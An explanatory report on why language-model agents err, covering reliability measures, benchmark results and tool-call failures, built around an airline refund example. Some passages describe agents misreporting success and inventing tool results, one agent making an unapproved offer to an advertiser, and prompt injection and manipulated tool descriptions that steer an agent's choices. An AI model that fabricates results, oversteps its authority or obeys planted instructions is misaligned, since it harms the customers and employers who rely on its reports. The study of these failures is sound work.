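# Why AI agents built on language models make mistakes, and whether the mistakes can be reduced to zero

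## What is an AI agent, and what counts as an error?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking an action, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Most current agents run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. A chatbot uses such a model to write a reply and then waits for the next message, while an agent uses the model in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back to the model as new text, and the model picks again. These agents write and test software, search the web and handle customers' bookings.

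AI agents also make mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, discusses such failures as a matter of reliability, meaning how far a system functions as its developer or user intends. If a chatbot misstates a refund rule, the person reading it may catch the error, but an agent that makes the same mistake can pay out the refund. Bengio and colleagues consider agents the more serious reliability risk because their failures do damage directly and people have fewer chances to step in.

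### One refund, step by step

An airline refund shows where errors can enter. The rules in this example come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for customer-service agents. Its airline agent must follow a written policy and has six tools that read the airline's database and six that change it.

Suppose a customer writes that she is ill, cannot fly next week and wants her money back. She has two economy reservations, both made weeks ago. The one for next week has travel insurance that covers illness, and the one for next month has no insurance. Under the policy, the agent may cancel a trip that has not begun if the customer booked it in the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if the ticket is business class, or if insurance covers the customer's reason. So the agent may cancel only next week's trip.

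The harness, the ordinary software around the model, combines the policy, a description of each tool and the conversation so far into the text the model will read. The model can already make a mistake when it reads the request. For example, it may treat the message as a request to move the flight to another date.

The agent then makes a plan, which some agents write out and others leave implicit in their next action. A sound plan is to get the customer's user ID, look up her reservations, check the conditions, set out the details, and cancel only after she explicitly says yes. Leaving out the check could lead to a cancellation that the rules forbid, because the cancellation tool does not check the rules itself. The agent's policy includes a warning about this.

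The model then chooses a tool, and it should start with one that only reads data. Calling the cancellation tool first is the wrong choice, even though the tool exists and the customer asked for a cancellation.

To use a tool, the model must also fill in its arguments, the values the tool needs to run. The tool's name and arguments together make up a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function. For a cancellation, the crucial argument is the reservation's ID. If the model confuses the ID of next month's trip with the ID of next week's, it gets no error message, because both IDs are valid.

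The harness runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, where the model has to read it correctly. A reservation record, for example, holds flights, passengers, payment methods, insurance and booking time. The model may attribute one trip's insurance to another trip, or treat a failed call as a success.

Finally, the model either repeats the cycle or stops. It may stop too soon and tell the customer that her refund is on its way when no cancellation has gone through. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an outcome with a similar example. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. An agent may also continue too long and offer compensation that the customer never asked for, which the policy forbids.

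This cycle of reasoning, acting and observing goes back to ReAct, a method from 2023. It remains the dominant design, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail. Those papers name more than sixty kinds of error. *Beyond the Leaderboard* sorts most of them by the stage where they arise, such as calling tools, planning, or keeping track of a long task.

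### Wrong steps, failed tasks and poor choices

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its steps on one attempt at a task. The step error rate is the probability that a single step is wrong, and the task failure rate is the probability that the whole task ends in a wrong result.

An agent can take a wrong step and still complete the task. If it mistypes the customer's user ID, the lookup finds nobody, the agent asks her again, and the refund goes through. The agent might also skip the eligibility check and cancel next week's trip, which happens to qualify. A test that checks only the final state of the database would count this as a success, but the same procedure will fail with the next customer who has no insurance.

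Wrong steps matter most when they change the agent's environment. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated steps that change the environment from those that do not, and looked for the earliest deviation that turned a success into a failure. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, each additional deviation in a state-changing step cut the odds of success by up to 92%. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, a 92% cut would lower the odds from 4:1 to 0.32:1, which is a success rate of about 24%.

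Some choices are poor without being errors. An agent that looks up the same reservation three times wastes time and money, but the customer still gets her refund. Anthropic describes a comparable choice for agents that use a web browser: they can extract a page's text or take screenshots, and which is more efficient depends on the page. But one of the classifications that Albayaydh and colleagues review lists redundant calls among its seven types of tool error. When asking whether errors can be reduced to zero, it makes more sense to count a step as an error only if it breaks a rule, rests on a misreading of the facts or leads away from the intended result. Otherwise an agent without errors would have to find the best action every time, which nobody expects of human staff.

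"Intended" is ambiguous, because the developer and the user may intend different things. Our customer might also want a refund for next month's trip, in which case a refusal is correct by the airline's standard but a failure by hers. Barres and colleagues settle such conflicts by making the policy binding, but written standards also have faults. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better solution than the test allowed for. Princeton HAL, a project that compares agents, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks on its *Benchmark* page. It also explains that some of the answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. Sierra, the company behind the tests, has since made a broad set of corrections. A measured failure rate therefore includes errors in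 the test as well as errors by the agent, and the test's share of the total grows as agents improve.

A wrong refund can also be deliberate. Someone might plant a sentence in a booking record that instructs the agent to pay, an attack called prompt injection. Or training might have left the model with a goal at odds with the airline's, so that it produces false reports of success because such reports scored well in training. Bengio and colleagues treat attacks and misaligned goals separately from unintended failures. This separation is useful because an error rate describes the requests that happen to come in, whereas an attacker searches for the rare request that fails. An agent that errs once in a million ordinary conversations could still fail every time against an attacker who has found a sentence that works. The question of whether mistakes can be reduced to zero is about unintended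 failures.

### Why the same agent acts differently on the same input

The same agent may follow different trajectories when given the refund request twice. Part of this variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely.

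Setting the temperature to zero should make a model's output repeatable, but in practice it usually doesn't. Thinking Machines' 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which one model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

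The cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions very slightly affects the sum. That order varies with the number of requests the server processes together, which depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order stayed fixed, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test with a smaller model.

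An agent has more sources of variation than a chatbot, and the loop magnifies them. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) points to tools that return different results from one run to the next, such as a search for free seats repeated an hour later. Every token and every result also becomes part of what the model reads at the next step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories of coding agents for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They found that runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and that these small differences grew into different strategies for solving the problem.

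Much of this variation does no harm. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times each on 19 everyday tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated runs scored 0.87 for similarity in which tools they called and in what order, and 0.69 for similarity in the arguments they gave those tools. Part of that gap arises because the scoring counts the arguments as entirely different whenever two runs call different tools. Variation in arguments had no detectable relation to success; for example, a search for "alice" finds the same contact as a search for "Alice". Variation in tools was related to success, with 90.2% of runs correct where the sequence of tools was stable and 61.2%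 where it was not. Hard or vague tasks may cause both the instability and the failures, so the comparison does not prove that one causes the other.

Models also differ widely in how often repeated runs of the same task diverge. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that runs of a Llama model had diverged by the second step on about half the tasks, while runs of Claude and GPT-5 had done so on 4 to 6%.

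An agent can fail consistently, as Abichandani and colleagues note. One that cancels next month's trip every time would be an example. Removing randomness can also make an agent worse. One coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, with the same harness. If an agent is fully repeatable, its errors are too, so developers can find them more easily, but they still have to fix them.

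### Four meanings of "zero errors"

Someone who asks for an agent with zero errors could be asking for any of four things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

The easiest result to get is a clean run, in which the agent handles a day's refunds and nobody finds a mistake. Clean runs are common and prove little. If an agent fails on one refund in a hundred, and the failures are independent, it will still handle 100 refunds without a failure about 37% of the time.

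A failure rate below a stated bound is a more serious demand. The airline might require fewer than one wrong refund in 10,000. People often call such a rate "practically zero", but at a million refunds a year it allows nearly 100 wrong ones. The bound holds only for the mix of requests on which the rate was measured. A rate measured on simple cancellations is a poor guide to how often the agent will mishandle group bookings with half the flights already flown.

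The airline can also make one kind of error impossible by design, which is zero by construction. For example, it could rewrite the cancellation tool to reject every trip that has already begun. Nothing the model writes could then cancel such a trip, provided that the code and the booking data are right. The same method works for the time of booking and the cabin class, because the database holds both. It works less well for insurance, because here the model has to judge whether the customer's policy covers her stated reason. It also wouldn't help a customer who had insured both her trips, because the tool would accept either trip's ID, including the wrong one.

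Finally, "zero errors" can mean no error on any possible input, including any phrasing, language, contradictory story, or state of the database. Testing cannot establish this because there are too many possible inputs to try. It would take a proof based on an exact statement of the right action in every case, which an airline policy in ordinary English doesn't provide.

Whether agents' mistakes can be reduced to zero therefore depends on which of these we mean. The February 2026 findings of Bengio and colleagues mainly concern the failure rate. They report that since January 2025 AI systems have generally become more reliable and many kinds of failure, including invented facts, have become less likely, though mistakes remain common on more complex tasks. They also find that no combination of methods ensures the high reliability that critical domains require. New training methods and access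 to tools lower the failure rate but usually do not eliminate failures. This finding applies a demanding standard to the methods available at the time, so it does not settle how low the rate can go. It also leaves open the possibility that an airline could rule out some particular errors altogether by changing a tool.

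## How often do agents fail, and how consistent are they?

Most figures on how often agents fail come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of grading the results, so that researchers can compare agents. The main score is usually the average success rate, which was about two-thirds for the best agents in two benchmarks of office work from the second half of 2026. The average depends heavily on which tasks are chosen, including how long they are. The research group METR measures a task's length by the working time a skilled person would need. The average also doesn't show whether an airline's agent that handles a refund correctly today will handle the same request correctly tomorrow.

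### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Both equal the success rate when k is 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Pass@k suits a programmer who asks for ten versions of a fix, runs the tests on each and keeps one that works. It is the wrong measure for airline refunds, because the agent has to get each refund right on the first attempt.

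If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a one in 100 million chance of failing eight attempts in a row, but only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight.

The 43% figure holds only if every task carries the same 10% risk of failure. An agent could also average 90% by always succeeding on nine tasks in ten and always failing on the rest. Its pass^8, averaged over the tasks, would be 90%. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when the risk is the same on every task, and it can never exceed the average. So an average of 90% is compatible with any pass^8 from 43% to 90%.

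An agent that fails on the same tasks every time is far easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably. If an airline's agent always mishandles group bookings, the airline can send those to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. But if the agent fails on a random tenth of all requests, staff have to check every request because the airline can't predict which ones will fail.

Researchers estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in five runs out of six. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs, and five of them avoid the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs include a success. In general, with c successes in n runs, pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k) and pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

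### Twenty attempts at the same office task

Real agents fall between the two extremes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business workflows in retail, hotel booking, car insurance and internal staff support. Each agent had a written policy and tools to read and change a set of databases. Another language model played the customer or employee and supplied missing details when the agent asked. Every model attempted every task 20 times, each time starting from a fresh copy of the databases. An attempt counted as a success only if the databases ended up with every required change and no others. On 30 of the tasks, the agent's final message also had to meet a requirement, such as not revealing a confidential detail.

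The study first appeared in August 2026 and has since added newer models. Four of them illustrate how differently agents with similar averages can behave:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks with 20 successes | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks with no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
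| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

The averages of Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 differ by less than the margin of error. But Opus 5 succeeded all 20 times on almost twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4, and failed all 20 times on more than twice as many. Tasks that it never completed account for 62% of its failures, compared with 26% for GPT-5.4. An employer could in principle prevent most of Opus 5's failures by giving those tasks to someone else. Most of GPT-5.4's failures are spread over 334 tasks that it sometimes completes.

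Even GPT-5.4's failures are far from evenly spread. If its 65% success rate applied equally to every task, it would succeed 20 times out of 20 on about one task in 5,000, and it actually did so on a quarter of them. (Li and colleagues give its pass^20 as 31%. They raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which gives partial credit to a task with 19 successes.)

Many of the failures would be easy to miss, because a log of valid tool calls and a normal ending is weak evidence that an agent has done the work. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had called at least one tool that changes data and had then ended the conversation normally. In 67%, this was true and the last tool result contained no error message. Comparing the databases with the correct versions revealed a wrong value in a record in 78% of the failed attempts,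 a change that should not have been there in 43%, and a missing required change in 25%.

### Results on the newest models

The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time persists in models from late 2026. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents over simulated working days in 60 occupations, with a language model playing their colleagues. Its 100 tasks are technically easy, but they are hard because the agent must know what it may decide, promise or pass on. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on 68.2% of the tasks in a single run. Over three runs, it succeeded at least once on 84.0% of the tasks and every time on 50.0%.

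In one task, the agent is a television station's programming director on a day when a network broadcast displaces a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything right on one of its three attempts. On the other two, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. It later tried to withdraw one offer, but the advertiser had already received it. This kind of lapse was common among all the models. They passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work, but only 61.3% of the checks on discretion and fairness that depended on their relationships with colleagues.

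Models are also inconsistent on a much simpler test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models had no tools and answered in a single reply. The 544 questions, also from November 2026, come in families of four that test the same skill with different names, layouts or other details.

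The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, under which a model must answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models met this standard on an average of 85.8% of the families, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. The stricter standard also widened the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

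On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. The models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer did little to prevent them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its success on whole families of mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its success on whole families of vision questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. This is a concern for agents that operate software by looking at screenshots.

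GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly consistent on individual questions. It answered 97.8% of them correctly on a single try and 97.5% correctly on all four tries. But it had mixed results on 34% of the simulated working days. A model that is consistent on short questions can therefore be inconsistent as an agent, because an agent's loop gives two runs many more chances to diverge.

### Robustness, confidence and severity

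An agent can also be unreliable in ways that repeated runs of the same task don't reveal. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapted four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics for them:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; same use of time, money and other resources |
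| Robustness | Success despite tool faults; despite changes in data formats and tool interfaces; despite rewordings of the task |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how serious the violations are |

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 research tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline requests from τ-bench. The agents attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded every task in five ways, altered data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

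The study's main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. The project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists average success rates from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the overall reliability score includes measures on which almost every agent does well, such as robustness, where even the least accurate agent scores 0.92.

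The metric for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. (An earlier version of the formula gave every mixed task a zero. The team corrected it after outside readers reported the mistake.)

In the dashboard's mid-2026 results, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show that the success rate rose from 60.3% to 79.5% between these successive OpenAI models, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. With five runs per task, a score of 0.83 means that GPT-5.5 still succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.5's page, Princeton's *Agent*, gives it an overall consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks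 and 0.61 on GAIA, where the work is more open-ended.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem, so its runs vary more. The metric may explain part of the result, since an agent that always fails counts as consistent. One agent succeeded 16.7% of the time and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while another succeeded 71.1% of the time and scored 0.71. In *Humanity's First Exam*, where consistent failure earns no credit, the larger models from each company mostly did better, although Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon beat its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon.

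Tool faults did surprisingly little harm. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for robustness to faults, where 1 means they succeeded as often as they did without faults. Rewording the task caused more trouble, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Some agents can therefore have more trouble when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" than when a tool times out.

An agent that sometimes fails can still be useful if it signals which of its results are doubtful. This requires both calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, for example if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of all tasks could achieve this by stating 80% every time, which wouldn't help identify the failures. Discrimination measures how well the stated confidence separates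 successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly in Claude. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models in the study did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard, with a success rate of 80.0%, has a discrimination score of only 0.54. If the airline's staff checked the refunds that agent was least certain about, they would catch few more errors than by checking refunds at random.

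Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to rate the severity of the agents' rule violations on the airline tasks. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. They describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. GPT-5.5 broke a rule about 6% of the time, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs.

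### Do benchmarks overstate failure?

Some of the recorded failures come from errors in the benchmark. The Princeton team used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because the other 24 have known faults. In results from spring 2026, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had a success rate of 51.6% on all 50 tasks (Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*) and 67.7% on the 26 sound ones (Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). If both figures describe the same runs, the flawed tasks accounted for about two-thirds of its recorded failures. It still failed almost a third of the time on the sound tasks.

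Bad answer keys also distort calibration, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration score was 0.68 on the full set and 0.81 on the sound tasks. But bad keys don't explain inconsistency well. If the key is wrong, an agent that acts correctly will fail on every run. When the same agent passes a task on some runs and fails it on others, that usually means it is able to do the task correctly. Ambiguous tasks are an exception, since an agent may interpret them differently from run to run.

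Simulated users can also cause errors. In Thinkingbox, an automatic check flagged 6.3% of the simulated users' replies for claims that contradicted the record or weren't supported by their instructions. Human reviewers confirmed about half of a sample of these flags.

Other benchmark faults make agents look better than they are. The Princeton team found that agents could get the answers to GAIA tasks, for example from copies of the benchmark on the web, and blocked these routes for the final version. On 477 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks, an agent could pass by leaving the database in the correct state, even if it told the customer something false. In CoworkerBench, two human reviewers agreed with the automatic judge on about 95% of 150 runs. In all eight cases where they disagreed, the judge had passed a run that the reviewers failed.

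The selection of tasks probably exaggerates failure more than grading errors do. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. CoworkerBench has 100 tasks, chosen from 3,354 candidates, and at least one of four models had failed each task chosen. Li and colleagues don't claim that their workflows are a representative sample of office work. An airline therefore can't infer its own failure rate from any of these benchmarks. It would have to test the agent repeatedly on the requests that its customers actually send.

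People fail some of these tasks too. Individual people working without tools got 9% of the tested questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong. For CoworkerBench, Barres and colleagues had professionals do the agent's job, and those without an AI assistant got through only 6.2% of their working days without failing a check. They were new to the simulated company, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, so they would presumably do much better in their own jobs.

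## Why do agents choose or use the wrong tool?

An agent acts only through tool calls, and a call can go wrong before the model writes it, while the model writes it, or after the tool has run. The model receives a short text with the tool's name, a description of what the tool does, and a list of arguments, but not the tool's code. For example, an airline's cancellation tool might have the name "cancel_reservation", a one-sentence description, and one argument, "reservation_id".

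If an agent has a dozen tools, the harness can put all their descriptions into the context, which is everything the model reads before its next step. Descriptions of thousands of tools would not fit, so the agent has to search for suitable tools first. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) outlines the usual procedure. Software retrieves a short list of tools whose descriptions are close in meaning to the request and adds them to the context. The model then picks one from the list, so it can't pick the right tool if the list doesn't include it.

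The model then writes the tool's name, followed by the arguments. After the harness runs the tool, the model can still misread the result or respond badly to an error message.

### Seven kinds of faulty call

*ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models on 150 requests about films, patents, travel and other subjects, and sorted their errors into seven types. The first four examples below come from those tests, and the last three are made up.

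| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Too few calls | The user wants a film's details and the US services that stream it, and the agent looks up only the details |
| Wrong argument value | The user wants jokes about food, and the agent requests jokes about the workplace |
| Invented argument name | The agent writes "releasestart" where the film tool expects "startyear" |
| Wrong argument type | The agent supplies the text "True" where the tool expects a true-or-false value |
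| Repeated call | The agent looks up the same reservation three times |
| Invented tool name | The agent calls "refund_customer", which is not among the airline's tools |
| Invalid format | The agent leaves out a bracket, and the harness can't read the call |

Software can detect an invalid format, an invented tool or argument name, or a wrong type by comparing the call with the list of tools. The harness in ToolScan did this and told the model what to correct, which raised the success rate. A wrong value is harder to catch, because a call that cancels the wrong trip can still be valid. The Thinkingbox tests showed that such errors remain common in 2026 models.

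The best model tested in ToolScan, a version of GPT-4, completed 73% of the requests, though the models tested are now old. The most common error was making too few calls. Some models stopped after answering the first part of a request. Others confused similar tools, such as a patent search by title and one by title and date. Models were less accurate when the tools had similar names.

The seven types have no separate category for choosing a real but unsuitable tool, but *CRITICTOOL* (2025), another test of faulty calls, has one. It also separates the model's mistakes from tool failures, such as an unstable online service.

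### Why models invent missing arguments

Some wrong values come from the user's request. A customer with two reservations may write only "cancel my flight", and the agent should then ask which one she means. To study how often requests are faulty and how models respond, Wang, Shi and colleagues (*Learning to Ask*, 2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 real tools. Of the faulty requests, 56% left out essential information, 17% contained wrong information, 15% asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11% were ambiguous, such as a request for the director of a film when several films share its title.

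The researchers then built a test called NoisyToolBench by introducing these faults into clear requests and writing down the question an agent should ask about each. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, asked the right question for 52% of requests with missing information, 18% of ambiguous ones and 12% of those with wrong information, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini never asked.

Wang, Shi and colleagues blame the models' training in next-token prediction. The tool calls in the training examples presumably have their arguments filled in. When a model is calling a weather tool and reaches the city argument, the most likely continuation is the name of a city, even if the user never gave one.

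The study doesn't test this explanation directly, but it shows that the habit is easy to change. The researchers added an instruction to check before each call whether the user had supplied everything the tool needed, and to ask if not. When information was missing, GPT-4o then asked the right question 90% of the time, and o3-mini 78%. So next-token training doesn't prevent these models from noticing missing information, but they seldom checked for it without being told to.

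Asking the right question did not always lead to the right call. Under the new instruction, GPT-4o made all the expected calls for 58% of the requests that lacked information, up from 48%. The models in this study date from 2025 at the latest, and newer ones may ask more often.

### Calls to tools that do not exist

A model may also invent a whole tool. The harness would normally reject a call to such a tool, but the model can also make up the result. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to find a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have. It replied that it had used the tool and that the address was "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

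Their test covers 296 tools in two situations. In one, the user asks for a tool by name and the model has no tools. In the other, the model has a single tool that can't do the job, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both is a reply that the right tool is missing.

Yin and colleagues tested whether training a model to reason makes it invent more. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to train Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that required tools. One version had to write out its reasoning before each tool call, while the other called tools directly. When no tools were available, the original model failed 34.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% for the version that called tools directly and 90.2% for the version that reasoned first. Training on mathematics problems without tools also raised the failure rate.

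This evidence against reasoning is weaker than it looks. The version that reasoned first also learned much more from its training, scoring 0.45 on the training task compared with 0.28 for the other, so the two versions differed in more than reasoning. The judge, another language model, also counted a direct answer as an invented tool use, even when the answer mentioned no tool. And the effect was far smaller in large models. With no tools available, the failure rate rose from 1.0% in the standard version of Kimi-K2 to 4.4% in its reasoning version, and from 10.8% in DeepSeek-V3 to 17.6% in DeepSeek-R1.

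Large models had more trouble when they had one unsuitable tool. In that case, Kimi-K2 failed 15.5% of the time without reasoning and 21.3% with it. An agent seems more likely to make a mistake when it has some tool available than when it has none.

Prompting helped much less here than in NoisyToolBench. An instruction not to use tools that weren't provided lowered the trained Qwen model's failure rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest refusals lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

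### Finding one tool among thousands

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested what happens when an agent has to search for its tools. They turned a collection of database questions into 830 tasks and 4,450 small tools. Every task had at least two solutions that used different tools. In half of the experiment, the researchers disabled the first suitable tool that the agent tried. The agent then received a plain message that the tool was unavailable and that it should try another.

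The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 71.4% of the tasks when all the tools worked and 41.1% when one was disabled. GPT-4o fell from 60.5% to 38.4%. Wang, Hager and colleagues sorted the failures with a disabled tool by the stage at which the agent went wrong:

| Stage | What went wrong | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
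|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The right tool never appeared in the search results | 57% | 53% |
| Identification | The tool appeared, but the agent never used it | 26% | 25% |
| Chaining | The agent found only some of the tools it needed, or used them in the wrong order | 12% | 9% |
| Use | The agent tried the right tool but couldn't make it work | 6% | 14% |

Over half of the failures therefore happened before the search returned the right tool. The agent wrote the search queries itself, so some of these failures may be due to poor queries and the rest to poor matching by the search software.

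A second experiment removed the need to search for tools by putting the right ones in the context, along with a varying number of irrelevant ones. Gemini failed 211 tasks with three tools in the context and 510 with 81. Most of the increase came from failures to identify the right tool, which rose from about 70 to 280, while failures to use it rose from about 110 to 150.

Agents' poor recovery from a disabled tool seems to conflict with the Princeton tests described earlier, in which most agents coped well with tool faults. But the Princeton agents were mostly newer, and their tools failed at random, so retrying could work. An agent with a disabled tool has to find another way to do the task.

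By 2026, models had become fairly good at picking a tool for a single request, which Albayaydh and colleagues count as real progress. But they report that models do worse when they must keep track of a conversation, decide whether to use a tool at all, or make a long series of calls.

### How wording and order sway the choice

Agents increasingly use tools from public collections, where many developers offer tools for the same job. Most of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to language models. The model chooses between tools using only their descriptions, so the wording can determine which one it uses.

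A model's choice between tools can depend on their order and on claims in their descriptions. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the model two copies of the one tool needed for each of 258 requests. When the copies had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first one correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. They then added a sentence to one copy's description claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and should be used whenever possible, and tested both orders to cancel out the effect of position. GPT-4.1 used the advertised copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the plain copy in 10.5%.

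Blankenstein and colleagues measured models' preferences using ten groups of five interchangeable real tools from different providers, such as five weather services. They gave seven models 100 requests for each group. A model's bias is the share of its choices that would have to go to a different tool for all the tools to be chosen equally often. This equals ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|, where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i and K is the number of tools. A model that always chose the same weather service would score 0.8, and one with no preference would score 0. The seven models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the request in meaning. Familiarity also affected choice, since a small model came to favour one tool more after the researchers trained it further on text full of references to that tool.

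None of this makes the agent's answer wrong if the tools are interchangeable. A customer who wants tomorrow's weather doesn't care which of five good services supplied it, although the company may pay more than it needs to. In Faghih and colleagues' test, the added sentence changed which copy GPT-4.1 used but barely changed its overall rate of correct calls, which was 78.9% compared with 81.0%.

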